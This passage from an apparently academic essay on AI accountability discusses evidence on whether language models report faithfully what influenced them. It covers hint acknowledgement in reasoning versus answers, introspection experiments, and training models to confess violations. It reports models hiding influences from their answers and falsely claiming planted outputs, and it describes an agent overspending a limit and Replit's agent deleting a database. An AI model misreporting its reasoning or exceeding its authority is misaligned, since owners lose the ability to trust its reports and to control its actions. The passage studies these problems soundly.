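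The measured rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 68.3 per cent of cases according to one automated judge and 98.9 per cent according to another procedure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader standard of acknowledgement. The ranking of hints is probably more informative than any single figure.

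Young also compared what models wrote in their reasoning with what they wrote in their answers. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. This doesn't show that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, as Young concludes, because the prompt told them to select an answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. Still, a user who reads only the answer will miss most of these admissions.

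*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. Even incomplete stated reasoning may still be useful for monitoring models.

### Whether a model can observe itself

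A model that leaves something out of its reasoning might still report it correctly if asked, depending on whether it has *privileged access*, a way of learning about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

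Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried a more direct method on Anthropic's models. He recorded the network's pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the network during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. They almost never claimed to notice one when he had injected nothing, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have made up the other details they gave.

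Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" comes closest to a question about conduct. He inserted the word into the model's response where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it said it had intended the word. So the model's answer depends partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the transcript. But the model also claimed responsibility for an output that a researcher had planted, much as people defend a choice they didn't make when someone has secretly switched it.

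Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show real self-monitoring, because a model might detect only that something is unusual. To test this, they added trials in which the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any tampering with its internal activity. Four models with public weights frequently reported tampering in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states, which correct answers alone cannot establish.

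A forum does not need that much. If the agent's report changes whenever the reason it acted on changes, the owner can rely on the report, whatever mechanism links the two. But Singh and colleagues' first result matters for accountability, because an owner who is told only that "something odd was going on" does not learn why the agent spent the money.

The way people ask an AI system about itself greatly affects its answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its internal activity registered the injection. After reading a document which argued that AI systems can introspect, the model detected 39.9 per cent of injections instead of 0.3 per cent, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. A forum that accepts the first denial could miss information that the model can give.

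Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that some successes at introspection are easier than they look. They disturbed a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences and asked which sentence it was. The finished base model of OLMo 3 32B answered correctly in 89.6 per cent of trials under the most favourable setting, but in only 37.7 per cent when they introduced the disturbance a few layers later. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's internal activity. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network. The location of a disturbance is therefore easy to detect from the network's activity, and reporting it doesn't show that a model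 can report how it weighed a discount against a spending limit. The classifier's success also means that a developer may sometimes be able to read information from the network that the model cannot yet report.

### Training a model to report its violations

If models don't report their conduct accurately by default, developers can try to train them to. In December 2025, OpenAI published work on training models to confess when they depart from their instructions. The idea suggests a strong objection to the view that accountability requires understanding. A model that accurately reported each of its violations might give a forum what it needs without understanding why the violations matter, just as a smoke alarm is useful without understanding why fire is dangerous.

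There is some evidence that models can report what guides their decisions. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a choice, then asked them what the weights were, much like asking a purchasing agent how heavily it weighs price against delivery time. They say the models reported the weights accurately, and that the study had strong controls against the models inferring the answer from the text they were given. The researchers who ran the study noted, however, that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work showing that training can improve this ability, and that a model needs less training data to explain itself than to explain another model.

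Even imperfect reports could save the owner a great deal of work. Suppose an agent breaks the limit on 10 of 10,000 orders, reports 9 of those violations, and falsely reports a violation on 1 per cent of the other orders. The owner would get about 109 reports, of which only 9 are true, but checking those 109 orders instead of all 10,000 would uncover nine-tenths of the violations. This works whether or not the agent understands why anyone objects to the violations.

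One difficulty is that whoever scores the reports during training must know whether the model broke its instructions. This is easy if the rule is a $500 limit, but much harder if the agent chose a supplier for a bad reason and paid a normal price. Training will therefore work best on violations that the forum could have discovered anyway, and developers have to hope that the model will also report hidden ones truthfully. They can test this by planting temptations where they can tell whether the model gave in, but a model that passes might still misreport its conduct when it faces a temptation nobody thought to plant.

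The reply is also weaker for norms than for numerical limits. A developer who asks a model to be faithful to the owner's intentions wants it to report when it departs from them. To do so reliably in new situations, the model would have to recognise that buying forty boxes of the cheapest paper defeats the purpose of an instruction to restock sensibly, even if it breaks no stated rule. That takes much of what this debate means by normative understanding. The model doesn't have to care about the purpose, so Véliz could still say that something is missing, but a defender of the reply can no longer claim that no understanding is needed.

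### What an accurate report leaves undone

Suppose the purchasing agent accurately reports that it spent $740, that the limit was $500, that nobody had authorised more, and that it would have bought less without the discount. This report gives the owner nearly everything the information phase requires. It would also be good material for a person who has to answer to someone else, and Coeckelbergh's view is that a machine's output can only be such material.

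The agent's report doesn't yet establish whether the discount was a good enough reason to exceed the limit. To defend the purchase, the agent would have to maintain that the saving justified the extra spending, explain why it didn't ask first, and accept the implications, such as that it should do the same the next time a discount is about to end. Leighton and others deny that a language model can make such a commitment. The owner can judge the reason without the agent's help, but would then be assessing evidence rather than hearing the agent defend its decision.

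An apology doesn't show that an AI system has accepted criticism, because chatbots apologise easily. ChatGPT apologised to AI Weirdness for recommending, in a conversation that never took place, that a company hire a giraffe as its chief executive. Goedecke recounts in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin asked Replit's agent for a grovelling letter of apology to the company's support staff. A better test is to criticise the agent wrongly. If the owner complains about a $480 order, which was within the limit, and the agent apologises for breaking the limit, then its apology for the $740 order, which did break it, is no evidence that it accepted the criticism. An agent that defended the $480 order and admitted fault over the $740 one would at least be responding to whether the criticism was right.

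The correction must then outlast the conversation. For the purchasing agent, this requires a stored note, a new instruction or retraining. People can make these changes, and may do so more reliably than the agent would. Replit separated development databases from live ones to make such a deletion impossible, whether or not the agent had learned anything from the previous deletion.
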